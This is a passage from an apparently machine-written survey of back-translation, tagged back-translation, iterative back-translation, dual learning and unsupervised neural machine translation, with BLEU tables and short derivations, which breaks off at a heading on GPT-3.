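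The parallel is weaker on the source of the improvement. Scrambling a sentence adds no guidance on how to translate it, whereas a prompt contains instructions that somebody chose, and the student also learns their side effects. Dromedary's answers were too short, so the researchers prompted the model to write at length and trained a new version on the output. The share of its answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 57% to 61%, but its accuracy on the two-answer test fell from 85% to 83%. According to *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), many recent methods show the teacher a verified solution. In those methods, the prompt is in effect a human or externally checked label.

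Noise can also help the student overtake its teacher. If the student learns to match on scrambled sentences the 70% its teacher scores on clean ones, it may score above 70% on clean sentences itself, and the next round then starts from a better model. There is no similar reason to expect a student to overtake a prompted teacher.

He and colleagues trained on real data last, and noisy inputs improved results only after that stage. Dromedary's training had no comparable stage, since its few hundred human-written lines were used in the prompts. A closer equivalent of translation noise would be to have the model answer one wording of a question, train the student to give the same answer to other wordings, and then train it on human-written answers. Like He and colleagues' noise, this would expose answers that change with the wording but would not correct mistakes the model makes whatever the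 wording.

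## Back-translation: real outputs with machine-made inputs

Back-translation leaves the teacher's mistakes in the training data but moves them to the side of the pair that the student reads. To build an English–German system this way, researchers:

1. Train a reverse model, from German to English, on the parallel corpus.
2. Use it to translate a large collection of German text into English.
3. Pair each machine-made English sentence with the German sentence it came from.
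4. Train the English–German model on these pairs together with the real ones.

The extra text is therefore in the target language, whereas forward translation uses extra text in the source language. Suppose a German newspaper writes "Die Bank senkte gestern die Zinsen" (the bank cut interest rates yesterday). *Bank* can also mean a bench, so a weak reverse model might produce "The bench lowered interest yesterday". The English–German model then learns to produce a correct German sentence from a strange English one. This does little harm, because hardly anyone will ask it to translate a sentence like that. Omissions are worse, because if the reverse model leaves out "yesterday", the English–German model has to write *gestern* although the English doesn't mention it. Enough pairs like that could teach it to add details that aren't in the source.

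The zero-gradient identity doesn't apply here. In forward translation, the rate *q* in the push *q* − *p* came from the teacher's own output. In back-translation, it comes from human text. Let *P*(*y*) be the share of the German collection made up of sentence *y*, and let *G*(*x* | *y*) be the probability that the reverse model translates *y* as the English sentence *x*. By Bayes' rule, the German sentences that the student sees paired with *x* follow the distribution

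$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y)\,G(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,G(x \mid y')}$$

The student's own predictions don't appear in this formula, so the training updates don't cancel out, and training can correct the student's mistakes. *P* adds new information about what people write in German. *G* links that German to English, and any errors in *G* distort the link but leave the German text unchanged.

### From phrase tables to neural networks

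Back-translation is older than neural translation. The main parts of the statistical systems of the 2000s were a table of phrases and their translations, learned from the parallel corpus, and a language model, learned from target-language text, which favoured fluent output. In *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Machine Translation with Monolingual Resources*, Bertoldi and Federico (2009) adapted a Spanish–English system trained on 2.5 million United Nations sentence pairs to debates in the European Parliament. They treated the 1.3 million parliamentary sentences as if they were available in only one language, and used a system trained on the UN pairs to translate them into the other.

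| Phrase table learned from | Language model learned from | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| UN pairs | UN English | 22.60 |
| Real parliamentary Spanish, machine-made English | The same machine-made English | 23.68 |
| UN pairs | Real parliamentary English | 27.83 |
| Machine-made Spanish, real parliamentary English | Real parliamentary English | 28.10 |
| Real parliamentary pairs | Real parliamentary English | 32.80 |

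Text in the target language added 5.5 points, while text in the source language added only 1.1. But nearly all of the larger gain came from giving the real English text to the language model, and the back-translated pairs added 0.27 points.

A phrase-based system cannot produce a word form that never occurs in its parallel data, and its language model cannot supply the missing form. Czech nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a system may have seen *kniha* and *knihu* (a book, as subject and as object) but not *knihou*, the form needed for "with a book". In *Forms Wanted*, Bojar and Tamchyna (2011) used Czech text to add such forms to the system's vocabulary. They called the technique reverse self-training, a name that suits back-translation in general. In a second paper, *Improving Translation Model by Monolingual Data* (2011), they reported that it made translations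 into languages with richer word endings more grammatical, especially when the system had little parallel data.

Early neural systems had no separate language model, so they could not use German text that had no translation. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, tried two ways of training on such text. One paired each German sentence with a single meaningless word as its source, so the decoder had to predict each German word from the preceding ones alone. The other was back-translation.

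| English–German training data | BLEU, 2014 news test | BLEU, 2015 news test |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million real pairs | 19.9 | 22.8 |
| Plus German sentences with a dummy source | 20.4 | 23.2 |
| Plus 3.6 million back-translated German sentences | 22.7 | 25.7 |

When more than about half of the training examples had a dummy source, the network began to unlearn its dependence on the source sentence, because ignoring the source was correct for most examples. Even a bad translation trains the decoder to keep using the input.

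The same back-translated text improved a phrase-based system by only 0.7 points on the news tests, compared with 2.9 for the neural one. The phrase-based system's language model had already learned from the German news, just as Bertoldi and Federico's language model had learned from the parliamentary English.

Some of the neural gain had little to do with new text. On Turkish–English, with only 320,000 real pairs, back-translating 3.2 million English news sentences added 2.7 points on average. Back-translating the English side of the 320,000 pairs added 1.7 points without any new English. The small network had been memorising its training pairs, and a second version of each source sentence made this harder. New text did improve the wording. The English–German systems sometimes built German words that were not in the parallel data, and back-translation raised the share of these that were real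 or natural German from 74.9% to 82.5%.

Sennrich and colleagues also expected their method to tolerate translation errors better than self-training does, because people wrote the output side of its training data. They found that raising the reverse model's score by 6 BLEU points improved the final system by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. Bogoychev and Sennrich later compared the two methods, using a weaker and a stronger teacher for each.

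| | Gain in the teacher's BLEU | Gain in the student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish–English, back-translation | 9 | 1.1 |
| Finnish–English, forward translation | 6 | 2.0 |
| Estonian–English, back-translation | 6 | 4.7 |
| Estonian–English, forward translation | 2 | 3.2 |

For each point of teacher quality, the student's score changed two to three times as much in forward translation as in back-translation. But errors in machine-made inputs do little harm only once the reverse model is reasonably good. In the Estonian rows, the reverse model scored only 12 to 18 BLEU, and its quality mattered a great deal.

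Bogoychev and Sennrich's human raters also scored the back-translation system highest for fluency on the same originally French sentences. They gave it 4.05 out of 5, ahead of the system trained without synthetic data, with the forward-translation system last.

### Better results from worse sources

By 2018 the standard practice was to generate the source sentences with beam search. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) compared beam search with four alternatives. They added 24 million back-translated German sentences to 5.2 million real English–German pairs and varied only how the English was generated. Three of the alternatives changed how the reverse model chose each word: it took the most likely word (greedy search), sampled from its full distribution, or sampled from the ten most likely words. The last alternative added noise to the beam-search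 output by deleting 10% of the words, replacing 10% with a filler, and shuffling the rest by up to three positions.

In a separate test, using a reverse model trained on 640,000 pairs, they also measured the perplexity of each kind of English under a language model trained on human text. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text. A text has a perplexity of 75 if the language model gives each word a probability of 1 in 75 on average (a geometric average).

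| English side of the added pairs | BLEU, average of five news tests | Perplexity of the English |
|---|---|---|
| None (real pairs only) | 31.0 | 75 (human English) |
| Beam search | 31.8 | 72 |
| Greedy search | 32.0 | not measured |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest words | 32.9 | 87 |
| Beam search plus noise | 33.4 | 2,824 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.5 | 500 |

Sampled and noisy English sentences each produced more than twice the gain of neat translations. Yet the sampled sentences sometimes contained phrases with no counterpart in the German, such as an opening "Mr President", and the noisy ones were close to gibberish. Imamura and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sampling at the same time, using several sampled sources for each target sentence.

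Edunov and colleagues explained this by the variety of the input. Beam search always resolves an ambiguity in favour of the likelier option. Suppose that 900 German sentences contain *Bank* in its financial sense and 100 contain *Ufer*, the edge of a river. The reverse model always translates *Bank* as "bank", but gives *Ufer* a 60% chance of "shore" and a 40% chance of "bank". Beam search produces "shore" all 100 times, so the student sees "bank" 900 times, always paired with *Bank*, and never learns from this data that "bank" can also mean *Ufer*. Sampling produces "bank" for about 40 of the river sentences, so the student can learn which contexts call for *Ufer*.

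Their second piece of evidence was how easily the student fitted each kind of data. The student's perplexity on the German side of beam-search pairs dropped below 2 within five passes, well below its level on real pairs. Sampled and noisy sources made the German harder to predict, and the researchers interpreted this difficulty as a stronger training signal.

Noise helped only when there was enough real data. With 80,000 real pairs, the reverse model scored 13.5 BLEU, and beam-search sources gave better results than sampled ones. With 640,000 pairs (reverse model BLEU 24.3) or 5.2 million (28.3), sampled sources gave better results. Sampling probably did worse with little real data because a very weak model's translations contain so little correct information that random choices destroy too much of it.

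The researchers also measured how much improvement is lost when the inputs are machine-made. They trained a system on 640,000 sentence pairs, then added the remaining German sentences of the parallel corpus, paired with either their human English or machine-made English produced by sampling. The machine-made English gave 83% of the improvement from human English on news, and 67% on a mixture of text types closer to the parallel corpus. Machine-made inputs are thus a fairly good substitute for human ones when the outputs are the same human sentences.

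### Does noise only mark the data as synthetic?

The perplexities don't fit the variety explanation well. If the problem with beam search were that its output strays from natural English, sampled output should stray less. But the beam-search text had nearly the same perplexity as human English, while the sampled text had more than six times as much. Noise fits the explanation even less well, since deleting words adds no new ways of saying anything.

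Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, proposed that noise mainly shows the network which sources are synthetic. Machine-made English carries useful information about German and also some bad habits. A literal reverse model may turn "Gestern hat die Bank die Zinsen gesenkt" into "Yesterday has the bank the rates lowered", which keeps the German word order. A student trained on many such pairs learns to translate word by word, although normal English needs reordering. If the two kinds of data look alike, the student learns a blend:

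$$P(y \mid x) = w(x)\,P_{\text{syn}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\,P_{\text{real}}(y \mid x)$$

where *w*(*x*) is the share of synthetic pairs among the training examples with a source like *x*. With 24 million synthetic pairs and 5 million real ones, *w* is about 83%. If synthetic pairs call for keeping the source's word order 80% of the time and real pairs 30% of the time (invented numbers), the student will keep it about 72% of the time. If every synthetic source is visibly scrambled, *w* for a clean sentence falls to zero and the student keeps the order 30% of the time, as it should.

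A direct marker should then work as well as noise. Caswell and colleagues put one reserved symbol, or tag, at the start of each back-translated source without changing the rest of the sentence. They did not tag the real pairs or the sentences the finished system had to translate.

| BLEU | Real pairs only | Plain back-translation | Noised | Tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (5 million real pairs, 24 million synthetic) | 32.1 | 33.1 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
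| English–Romanian (0.6 million real, 2.2 million synthetic) | 28.3 | 32.6 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| English–French (41 million real, 39 million synthetic) | 32.8 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 34.1 |

Tagging worked as well as adding noise on German and better on Romanian, where noise hurt somewhat, consistent with the experiment on 80,000 pairs. The French figures come from a single run of each system with untuned settings, so tagging's small advantage there means little, but the 3.6-point loss from plain back-translation is much larger.

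Matching results alone wouldn't show that noise and tags work for the same reason. Caswell and colleagues therefore ran four further tests on English–German:

- They scrambled the sources of the real pairs. Even when the system had never seen a well-formed English sentence, its score on ordinary English fell by only 2.5 points on the 2017 test. Noise thus removes little information, and it adds none.
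- They trained on back-translated pairs alone. Noise lowered the score from 31.2 to 30.3, although richer inputs should have raised it.
- They used noise and the tag together, which scored 34.5, no better than either alone.
- They scrambled the sources of both the real and the synthetic pairs, so that noise no longer separated them. The system scored 32.1, about the same as with no synthetic data. Adding the tag to the synthetic pairs raised this to 33.5, almost the gain that noise had given in the ordinary set-up.

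The last result is hard to explain if noise helps by adding variety, but it doesn't show that variety is worthless. These tests all used scrambled beam-search output, whereas sampling gives the student words that beam search never produces. The best evidence on sampling is a full-scale comparison on six news tests, in which the tagged system averaged 35.4 and the best system of Edunov and colleagues, which relied on sampling, averaged 35.3. If sampling offers any benefit beyond marking the data, it is small at this scale.

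When Caswell and colleagues added the tag to ordinary test sentences, the student's average score fell from 33.2 to 30.3, and it copied more words straight from the English, as the back-translated data does. The student had learned two styles of translation and switched between them according to the tag. A student trained without a tag or noise attended to the source more nearly word by word, which fits the idea that it had learned the literal style and applied it everywhere.

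Noise therefore seems to serve different purposes in forward translation and back-translation. In He and colleagues' experiments with forward translation, scrambling the source sentences helped because the student had to give the same translation for different versions of a sentence. Caswell and colleagues tried tagging forward-translated pairs and found no benefit, and often a loss of about 0.2 points. This makes sense because the source sentences in forward translation are real and read naturally. The machine-made sentences are the targets, and a tag on the input cannot stop the student from learning to write like them.

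### What the tag marks

Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, split the news tests by each sentence's original language. Many source sentences in these tests are human translations, and translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform, somewhat like machine output. Marie and colleagues added 25 million back-translated sentences to large parallel corpora for German and French, in both directions.

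On source sentences that people had originally written in the source language, untagged back-translation lowered the score in every test, by between 0.9 and 12.1 points. The worst case was English–French on the 2014 test, which fell from 38.2 to 26.1. With the tag, that score rose to 39.7, and across all the tests the change from the system without synthetic data was between −1.0 and +1.5. On source sentences that were translations, back-translation usually helped with or without the tag, by up to 10.4 points. (Test sets with many such sentences therefore flatter the method.)

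So the student had become good at translating sentences that resembled its synthetic inputs and worse at translating what people normally write. Tagging largely fixed this. In a further experiment, tagging the original sentences at translation time lowered their scores by 2 to 11 points, while tagging the translated sentences raised theirs in six of eight tests.

With only 200,000 real pairs and a million back-translated ones, back-translation helped on both original and translated text, by as much as 21 points, because the systems had seen so little of the target language. Marie and colleagues call the effect of the tag negligible in this setting. That is fair for most of their tests, but on originally English sentences from the 2018 test, the tag raised the gain for English–German from 5.4 points to 7.9.

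*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) treats the back-translation tag as a rough label for pairs whose target text was originally written in that language, assuming that the target side of the parallel corpus is mostly translation. To test this, the researchers used a classifier to find parallel pairs with original target text and tagged those too. This added at most 0.2 BLEU over tagging only the back-translated pairs, so the refinement matters less than separating back-translated pairs from parallel ones.

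A network can partly learn the distinction by itself. Bogoychev and Sennrich trained a French–English system on forward- and back-translated pairs, with a label at the start of each English sentence giving the language in which a person originally wrote it. The system had to predict this label from the French alone. It was right for 83% of training sentences and 69% of test sentences, where guessing would give about 50%. Since people had written or translated all the test sentences, the system can't have relied only on machine errors. It used either the style of translated text or its subject matter, which differs between French and English newspapers.

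The system correctly identified 89% of the originally French sentences but also labelled 51% of the translated ones as originally French. It could distinguish the two kinds of data to some extent but not reliably, which is presumably why an explicit tag still helps.

### How much synthetic text is too much

Text in the target language is nearly unlimited, so a developer has to decide when to stop adding it. Translation researchers who claim that too much does harm often cite a 2018 study in which Poncelas and colleagues trained German–English systems on steadily larger amounts of back-translated text. Burlot and Yvon's study of the same year suggests why harm is likely. According to Bogoychev and Sennrich, it found that machine translations are simpler than human ones and follow the original's word order more closely. A model can learn from them easily, but what it learns fits natural input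 less well.

There is no fixed ratio of synthetic to real pairs above which translation gets worse. Adding 39 million untagged synthetic pairs to 41 million real ones hurt an English–French system. On English–German, Edunov and colleagues used 226 million synthetic pairs with 5.2 million real ones, about 44 to 1, and reached 35.0 BLEU on the 2014 test, a record at the time.

They could use so much synthetic data partly because they showed the system each real pair 16 times as often as each synthetic one, which raised the share of real pairs from 2% of the corpus to about 27% of the training examples. With 24 million synthetic pairs, this oversampling greatly improved systems trained on beam-search or greedy sources, while those trained on sampled or noised sources didn't need it. The researchers' explanation was that beam-search pairs are too easy to teach the system much. If noise works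 as a marker of synthetic data, a second explanation is that when the student can't tell the two kinds of data apart, only a larger share of real pairs can lower *w*.

Caswell and colleagues tagged their 216 million synthetic pairs but still kept about 20% real pairs in each batch. When Marie and colleagues increased the back-translated text to as much as 150 million sentences, tags still prevented the largest losses on original text, but the systems scored lower than those trained on less synthetic data. A tag lets the student treat synthetic pairs differently from real ones, but both kinds share the same weights, and past some point additional synthetic text seems to crowd out the real pairs.

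### From 200 languages to language models

The largest published use of these lessons is probably Meta's project to translate between 200 languages, many of which have very little parallel text. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes two kinds of reverse model for producing back-translations, a large neural model that handles many languages and a set of old-fashioned statistical systems. The neural model was better in all but a few of the language directions where the researchers used both. Adding the statistical translations still improved the final system, and the researchers suggest this was because the two kinds of model make different errors. If so, the benefit is much like the one co-training seeks from a second view, except that the weaker model doesn't need to be accurate.

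The project also extended tagging to its other data. Besides back-translations, it had sentence pairs that a program had matched up automatically from web text, which are human writing on both sides but not always translations of each other. The researchers compared training without tags, with one tag for everything outside the most trusted data, and with different tags for different sources, and took the results as further evidence for Caswell and colleagues' account. (The fixed sentences that Li and colleagues added to their training pairs play the same part for a language model.)

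Back-translation needs good text in the target language, and many languages have little of it. Large language models can now write that text. In TopXGen (Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden, 2025), a language model writes paragraphs on many topics in a low-resource language, then translates them into a widely used one such as English. The researchers reasoned that these models write low-resource languages better than they translate into them, and that they translate well in the other direction. The resulting pairs are used to fine-tune a translation model or as examples in its prompt.

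This method keeps the direction of back-translation but replaces the human-written output with machine-written text. If the model writes Hausa with English turns of phrase, the student will learn to write them too, however carefully the English side is prepared. The method is attractive where there would otherwise be almost no text. Where real text exists, Edunov and colleagues' comparison suggests that it is better to use that text as the output and generate the input by machine.

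## Repeated back-translation, dual learning and unsupervised translation

In the experiments described so far, the reverse model only writes inputs for the other model, but it can also learn in turn. Once back-translation has improved an English–German model, that model can translate English text into German, and the resulting pairs can train a better German–English model. Hoang, Koehn and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated this exchange:

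1. Train a German–English model on the parallel corpus.
2. Use it to translate German text into English, and train an English–German model on these pairs and the parallel corpus.
3. Use that model to translate English text into German, and train a new German–English model on these pairs and the parallel corpus.
4. Return to step 2 with the new German–English model.

Each round of back-translation replaces the previous round's machine translations with new ones. The parallel corpus stays in the training data throughout, and the output side is always human text.

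The first reverse model has to be reasonably good. Hoang and colleagues stopped an English–German reverse model at three points in its training and used each version to generate synthetic data for a German–English system that scored 29.6 BLEU without it. The version that scored 10.6 added nothing, the one that scored 21.0 added 1.5 points, and the fully trained one, at 23.7, added 2.9. Another round of back-translation, with a deeper network, raised the reverse model to 27.9 and the final system by another 1.1 points. For English–German translation, the reverse model gained 5.7 points and the final system again gained 1.1.

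They then tested further rounds with only about 100,000 real pairs.

| BLEU | French–English | English–French | Farsi–English | English–Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 16.7 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| One round of back-translation | 22.1 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Two rounds | 22.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 17.1 |
| Three rounds | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| One round, phrase-based reverse model | 23.7 | 23.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

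The second round added between 0.4 and 1.2 points, and the third changed scores by at most 0.1. In the German experiments, the final system gained a quarter or less of what the reverse model had gained. If each model gains a quarter of what its partner gained, an initial improvement of 4 points leads to gains of 1, 0.25 and 0.06, which roughly explains why the gains fade so fast. Later rounds can only improve the inputs, because the text on the output side comes from the same collections every time.

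For French, starting with a better reverse model helped more than extra rounds of back-translation. One round with a phrase-based reverse model beat three rounds with neural ones by about a point in each direction, but it did slightly worse for Farsi.

### Rewarding a round trip

Iterative back-translation never scores a translation. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, had proposed a method that does, by translating each sentence into the other language and back. Suppose the method starts from a real English sentence *s*. The English–French model proposes two French translations, and each proposal *m* receives a reward:

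$$r = \alpha\,\log P_{\text{LM}}(m) + (1-\alpha)\,\log P_{BA}(s \mid m)$$

The first term is the probability that a French language model gives the translation, which measures fluency. The second is the probability that the French–English model, *P<sub>BA</sub>*, gives the original sentence when it reads the translation, which measures reconstruction. The two models then move in the directions

$$\nabla_{AB} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\,\nabla \log P_{AB}(m_k \mid s), \qquad \nabla_{BA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-\alpha)\,\nabla \log P_{BA}(s \mid m_k)$$

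where *K* is the number of proposals. The method does the same from a real French sentence, with the roles exchanged.

The update to the French–English model is back-translation, and the update to the English–French model is self-training with each pseudo-label weighted by its reward. If every sampled translation had the same reward, the average update to the English–French model would be zero, as it was for sampled pseudo-labels, so the model changes on average only because rewards differ.

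Suppose the English–French model translates "The bank has closed" as either "La banque a fermé" or "La rive a fermé", which means that the river bank has closed. The French–English model gives the original sentence a probability of 20% after the first proposal and 1% after the second. The logarithms are −1.6 and −4.6, and the rewards are close to these numbers because Xia and colleagues set α to 0.005. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018) applies the same reward to a single model that translates in both directions, and subtracts the average reward of the batch. In a batch of just these two proposals, the rewards would become about +1.5 and −1.5, and the English–French model would learn to prefer *banque*.

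The other update is less helpful here because it trains the French–English model to produce "The bank has closed" from both proposals, including the one about the river. If the English–French model keeps producing *rive*, the French–English model gradually learns to treat *rive* as meaning a financial bank, and the reward for the mistake goes up.

Xia and colleagues started from models trained on real pairs. They initially used real pairs for half of each training batch, then reduced this share to zero. They compared the method with one round of back-translation, using either 12 million real pairs or a tenth of them. The last column gives the BLEU score between English test sentences and the same sentences after translation into French and back.

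| Training data and method | English–French | French–English | English round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million pairs | 29.9 | 27.5 | 39.9 |
| 12 million pairs, dual learning | 32.1 | 29.8 | 51.8 |
| 1.2 million pairs | 25.3 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| 1.2 million pairs, back-translation | 25.6 | 23.2 | 30.1 |
| 1.2 million pairs, dual learning | 28.7 | 27.5 | 48.9 |

Dual learning with a tenth of the sentence pairs matched the French–English score of a model trained on all of them. It is unclear how much of this came from the reward, because the learning rate for the reward-weighted update was a hundredth of the rate for the back-translation update. Dual learning also generated new back-translations throughout training, while the competing system used one fixed set, so repeated back-translation might account for much of the gain.

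Other evidence is mixed. Hoang and colleagues report no gains from extensive experiments with their own version of dual learning. Microsoft used two forms of dual learning, one for text in a single language and one for sentence pairs, in the Chinese–English system described in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018). The theoretical paper *Dual Learning* (2020) proves that the method beats the two starting models under assumptions it describes as natural, and reports gains even when reconstruction is far from perfect.

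### Perfect round trips that translate nothing

The last column of the table shows that reconstruction can be a misleading measure of translation quality. The model trained with dual learning on 1.2 million pairs translated no better than the one trained on 12 million, yet its round-trip score was 9 points higher. Some of this difference is harmless. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, the model before dual learning translated "the majority of the growth" as *la plus grande partie de la croissance*, which came back as "most of the growth". After dual learning it wrote *la majorité de la croissance*, which came back almost unchanged. Both French versions are correct, but the second is easier to translate back.

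Taken further, however, the same pressure rewards outputs that are not translations. Let *S* be the source sentence and *M* the translation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{BA}(S \mid M)\big] \;\le\; -H(S \mid M) \;=\; I(S;M) - H(S)$$

where *H*(*S*) is the entropy of the source text, which training can't change, and *I*(*S*; *M*) is the information that the translation carries about the source. The reconstruction reward therefore measures how much of the source can be recovered, and it is highest when every source sentence has its own distinct output. A pair of models that copies its input satisfies this perfectly.

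Dual learning's reconstruction reward is the log-probability that a return model assigns to the original sentence given its translation. A correct translation often doesn't contain enough information to recover the original. The French sentences *Tu es prêt*, *Vous êtes prêtes* and four others all become "You are ready" in English, which doesn't mark the differences in gender, number and formality. If the six are equally likely, even the best possible return model recovers the right one only a sixth of the time, for a reward of about −1.8. Leaving the French sentence untranslated earns the maximum reward of 0 if the return model learns to copy it back.

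With α at 0.005, the fluency reward barely penalises a copy, even though an English sentence is poor French. If the French language model gives the copy a log probability of −120 and the true translation −40, the copy loses only 0.4, less than it gained in reconstruction. Xia and colleagues' models were protected mainly because each had already learned to translate and wrote from a vocabulary of 30,000 words of its output language, so it could hardly copy.

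Checking for fluency can't detect a private code that uses good French. Suppose the English–French model translates "Monday" as *mardi* (Tuesday) and "Tuesday" as *lundi* (Monday), and the French–English model reverses the swap. The French still reads naturally and every round trip returns the original sentence. Ten sentences in each language can be paired one to one in more than 3.6 million ways, all of which allow perfect reconstruction. A neural network won't find most of these pairings, because it has to treat similar sentences alike, but swapping two weekdays throughout is about as simple as translating them correctly.

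In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) used a very small experiment to show that networks trained on round trips can copy instead of translating. One "language" consisted of single lower-case letters and the other of single capitals, so *a* should be translated as *A*. They trained small networks only on round trips. The networks learned to change the case in all 10 trials when the two forms of a letter began with the same internal representation, but in only 2 of 10 when the forms began with separate ones. All 20 runs ended with zero reconstruction error, so the training loss did not distinguish the eight failures from the successes.

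Real sentence pairs rule out both copying and private codes, because a model that writes *mardi* for "Monday" makes errors on every pair that mentions Monday. Hoang and colleagues kept such pairs in every round. Without them, developers can prevent copying by limiting the output vocabulary to one language or giving each language its own decoder. Kim and colleagues also removed the signal that identified the input language to the encoder, and the Russian–English score rose from 4.3 to 11.9. These measures don't establish which French word means Monday, so that information has to come from the starting model.

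### Translation without a parallel corpus

In late 2017, two groups tried to train translation systems without any sentence pairs. They started from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The way words are arranged in these embeddings is partly shared between languages. In both English and French, for example, the words for months are close together and lie in a similar direction from the words for days. A program can therefore look for a mapping that aligns the two languages' embeddings, then treat the nearest French word as the translation of an English one.

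Unsupervised translation relies on people. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) points out that people wrote the text in both languages, that the two collections may contain translations of each other, and that evaluating the system still requires human translations.

Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, built one network with a shared encoder, whose word embeddings stayed fixed, and a separate decoder for each language. They matched the embeddings by starting from numerals, which French and English write the same way. Training then alternated between two tasks:

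- **Denoising.** The program swaps neighbouring words in a real sentence at random, and the network has to restore the original in the same language. Without the swaps, it could succeed by copying each word in turn and would learn nothing about sentence structure.
- **Back-translation on the fly.** The current network translates a small batch of real sentences, then trains to recover the originals from its translations. The next batch uses the updated network.

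| BLEU | French–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word substitution | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Denoising only | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Denoising and back-translation | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Same, plus 100,000 real pairs | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| 100,000 real pairs only, same network | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| All available real pairs, same network | 20.5 | 15.0 |

Denoising alone did worse than replacing words one at a time, because it never trained the network to translate from one language to the other. The researchers expected back-translation alone to fail too. An untrained network's translations are meaningless, so a network trained on them would learn to ignore its input and write plausible sentences, as Sennrich and colleagues' network had begun to do with too many dummy sources. The last two rows make the method look better than it was, since the constraints needed for unsupervised training also weakened the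 supervised versions. On English–French, a strong supervised system of the time scored 39, compared with 15 for the unsupervised one.

In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017), Lample, Conneau and colleagues started from a word-by-word translator. Its dictionary, learned without any translation pairs, was 84% accurate for French–English. At each iteration, the previous model translated all the text, and a new model learned to recover the originals from scrambled copies of those translations. The new model was also trained to denoise sentences and to make its encodings of the two languages indistinguishable to a second network that predicted the language.

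On English–French image captions, word-by-word translation scored 8.5. After one, two and three iterations, the score was 27.5, 31.7 and 32.8, compared with 56.8 for a model trained on the caption pairs. One French caption was first translated as "a photo a street crowded in city", then as "a picture of a street crowded in a city", and then as "a picture of a crowded city street". The captions suited the method unusually well because the researchers had made the two collections by splitting a translated set, so both described the same kinds of photograph. On news, the score rose from 6.3 to 15.1, about the same as the network scored when trained on 100,000 real pairs.

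The researchers tested the system with parts removed. The first iteration's score fell from 27.5 to 25.3 without the matched embeddings, to 25.4 without the translation task, and to 8.8 without either. The embeddings and the word-by-word translations give the network the same dictionary, and one of them was nearly enough. When the researchers removed the noise from the inputs, the score fell to 16.8, and they report that the model merely learned to copy.

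Lample and colleagues also used round-trip BLEU to decide when to stop training, since they had no translated sentences to check against. Its rank correlation with the true score was 0.95 during a training run but only 0.75 across different settings. Models chosen by round-trip BLEU sometimes scored 1 or 2 points below those chosen with 500 real pairs. The measure was useful partly because the models they compared already shared a roughly correct dictionary.

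### Distant languages and mismatched text

The languages in those tests were related, had similar word order and had plenty of text. Kim and colleagues tested a stronger unsupervised system on five languages, each paired with English. The system started from a language model pretrained on both languages in the pair. They compared it with supervised systems that used all the real pairs available for each language, which were few for Kazakh and Gujarati.

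| BLEU, into English | German | Russian | Chinese | Kazakh | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 23.8 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Real pairs only | 39.5 | 29.1 | 26.2 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Real pairs and back-translation | 43.6 | 30.8 | 25.9 | 12.5 | 14.2 |

A score of 1 or 2 means the output is useless. Even for German, 50,000 real pairs plus back-translation beat the unsupervised system trained on 100 million sentences in each language. For Russian, 20,000 pairs were enough.

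More text helped little. For German, training on one million sentences in each language scored within about 2 points of training on 100 million. The similarity between the two collections mattered much more. German–English scored 23.3 with news in both languages, but 11.5 when the German text came from United Nations documents. A similar change lowered Russian–English from 11.9 to 2.3. For English–Chinese, 1.7 million sentences of recent web news gave a score of 15.1, while 28.6 million sentences from news agencies, mostly from an earlier decade, gave 1.9. This is probably because the method matches words by the words that appear around them, which vary with subject and period.

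Kim and colleagues found that back-translation could not make up for a poor starting model. They pretrained one model on 10,000 sentences and another on 20 million, then varied the amount of text used for the translation stage. The first never became a reasonable translator with any amount of text, while the second reached 20 BLEU with only 100,000 sentences. They also describe how word order can get worse over rounds. A weak model translates word by word, so the next model trains on pairs in which the order hardly changes and reorders even less.

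The errors that remain in the better systems are ones that a round trip misses. One system translated a German headline beginning "Munich 1856: Four maps" as "Austrailia 1856: Eight things". Four and eight occur in the same contexts, so the starting model had no evidence of which English number *vier* corresponds to, and back-translation can't supply any. Artetxe and colleagues' system made the same kind of error, changing October to May and 1,073 deaths to 1,064.

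Starting with a phrase-based system is safer, because it can combine only phrases from its table. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) tests a recipe that first trains a neural model on such a system's output, then mixes in the neural model's own back-translations, and finally makes 30 training passes on those back-translations alone.

Languages without parallel text tend to lack the other conditions too. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Haddow, Bawden and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest public collection of translated text held about 280 million English–French pairs and 35,000 English–Fon pairs. Fon has around two million speakers in West Africa, and all of its pairs came from Jehovah's Witness publications. Finding Fon text that matches a collection of English news would be at least as hard as finding more translations.

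### Starting from GPT-3

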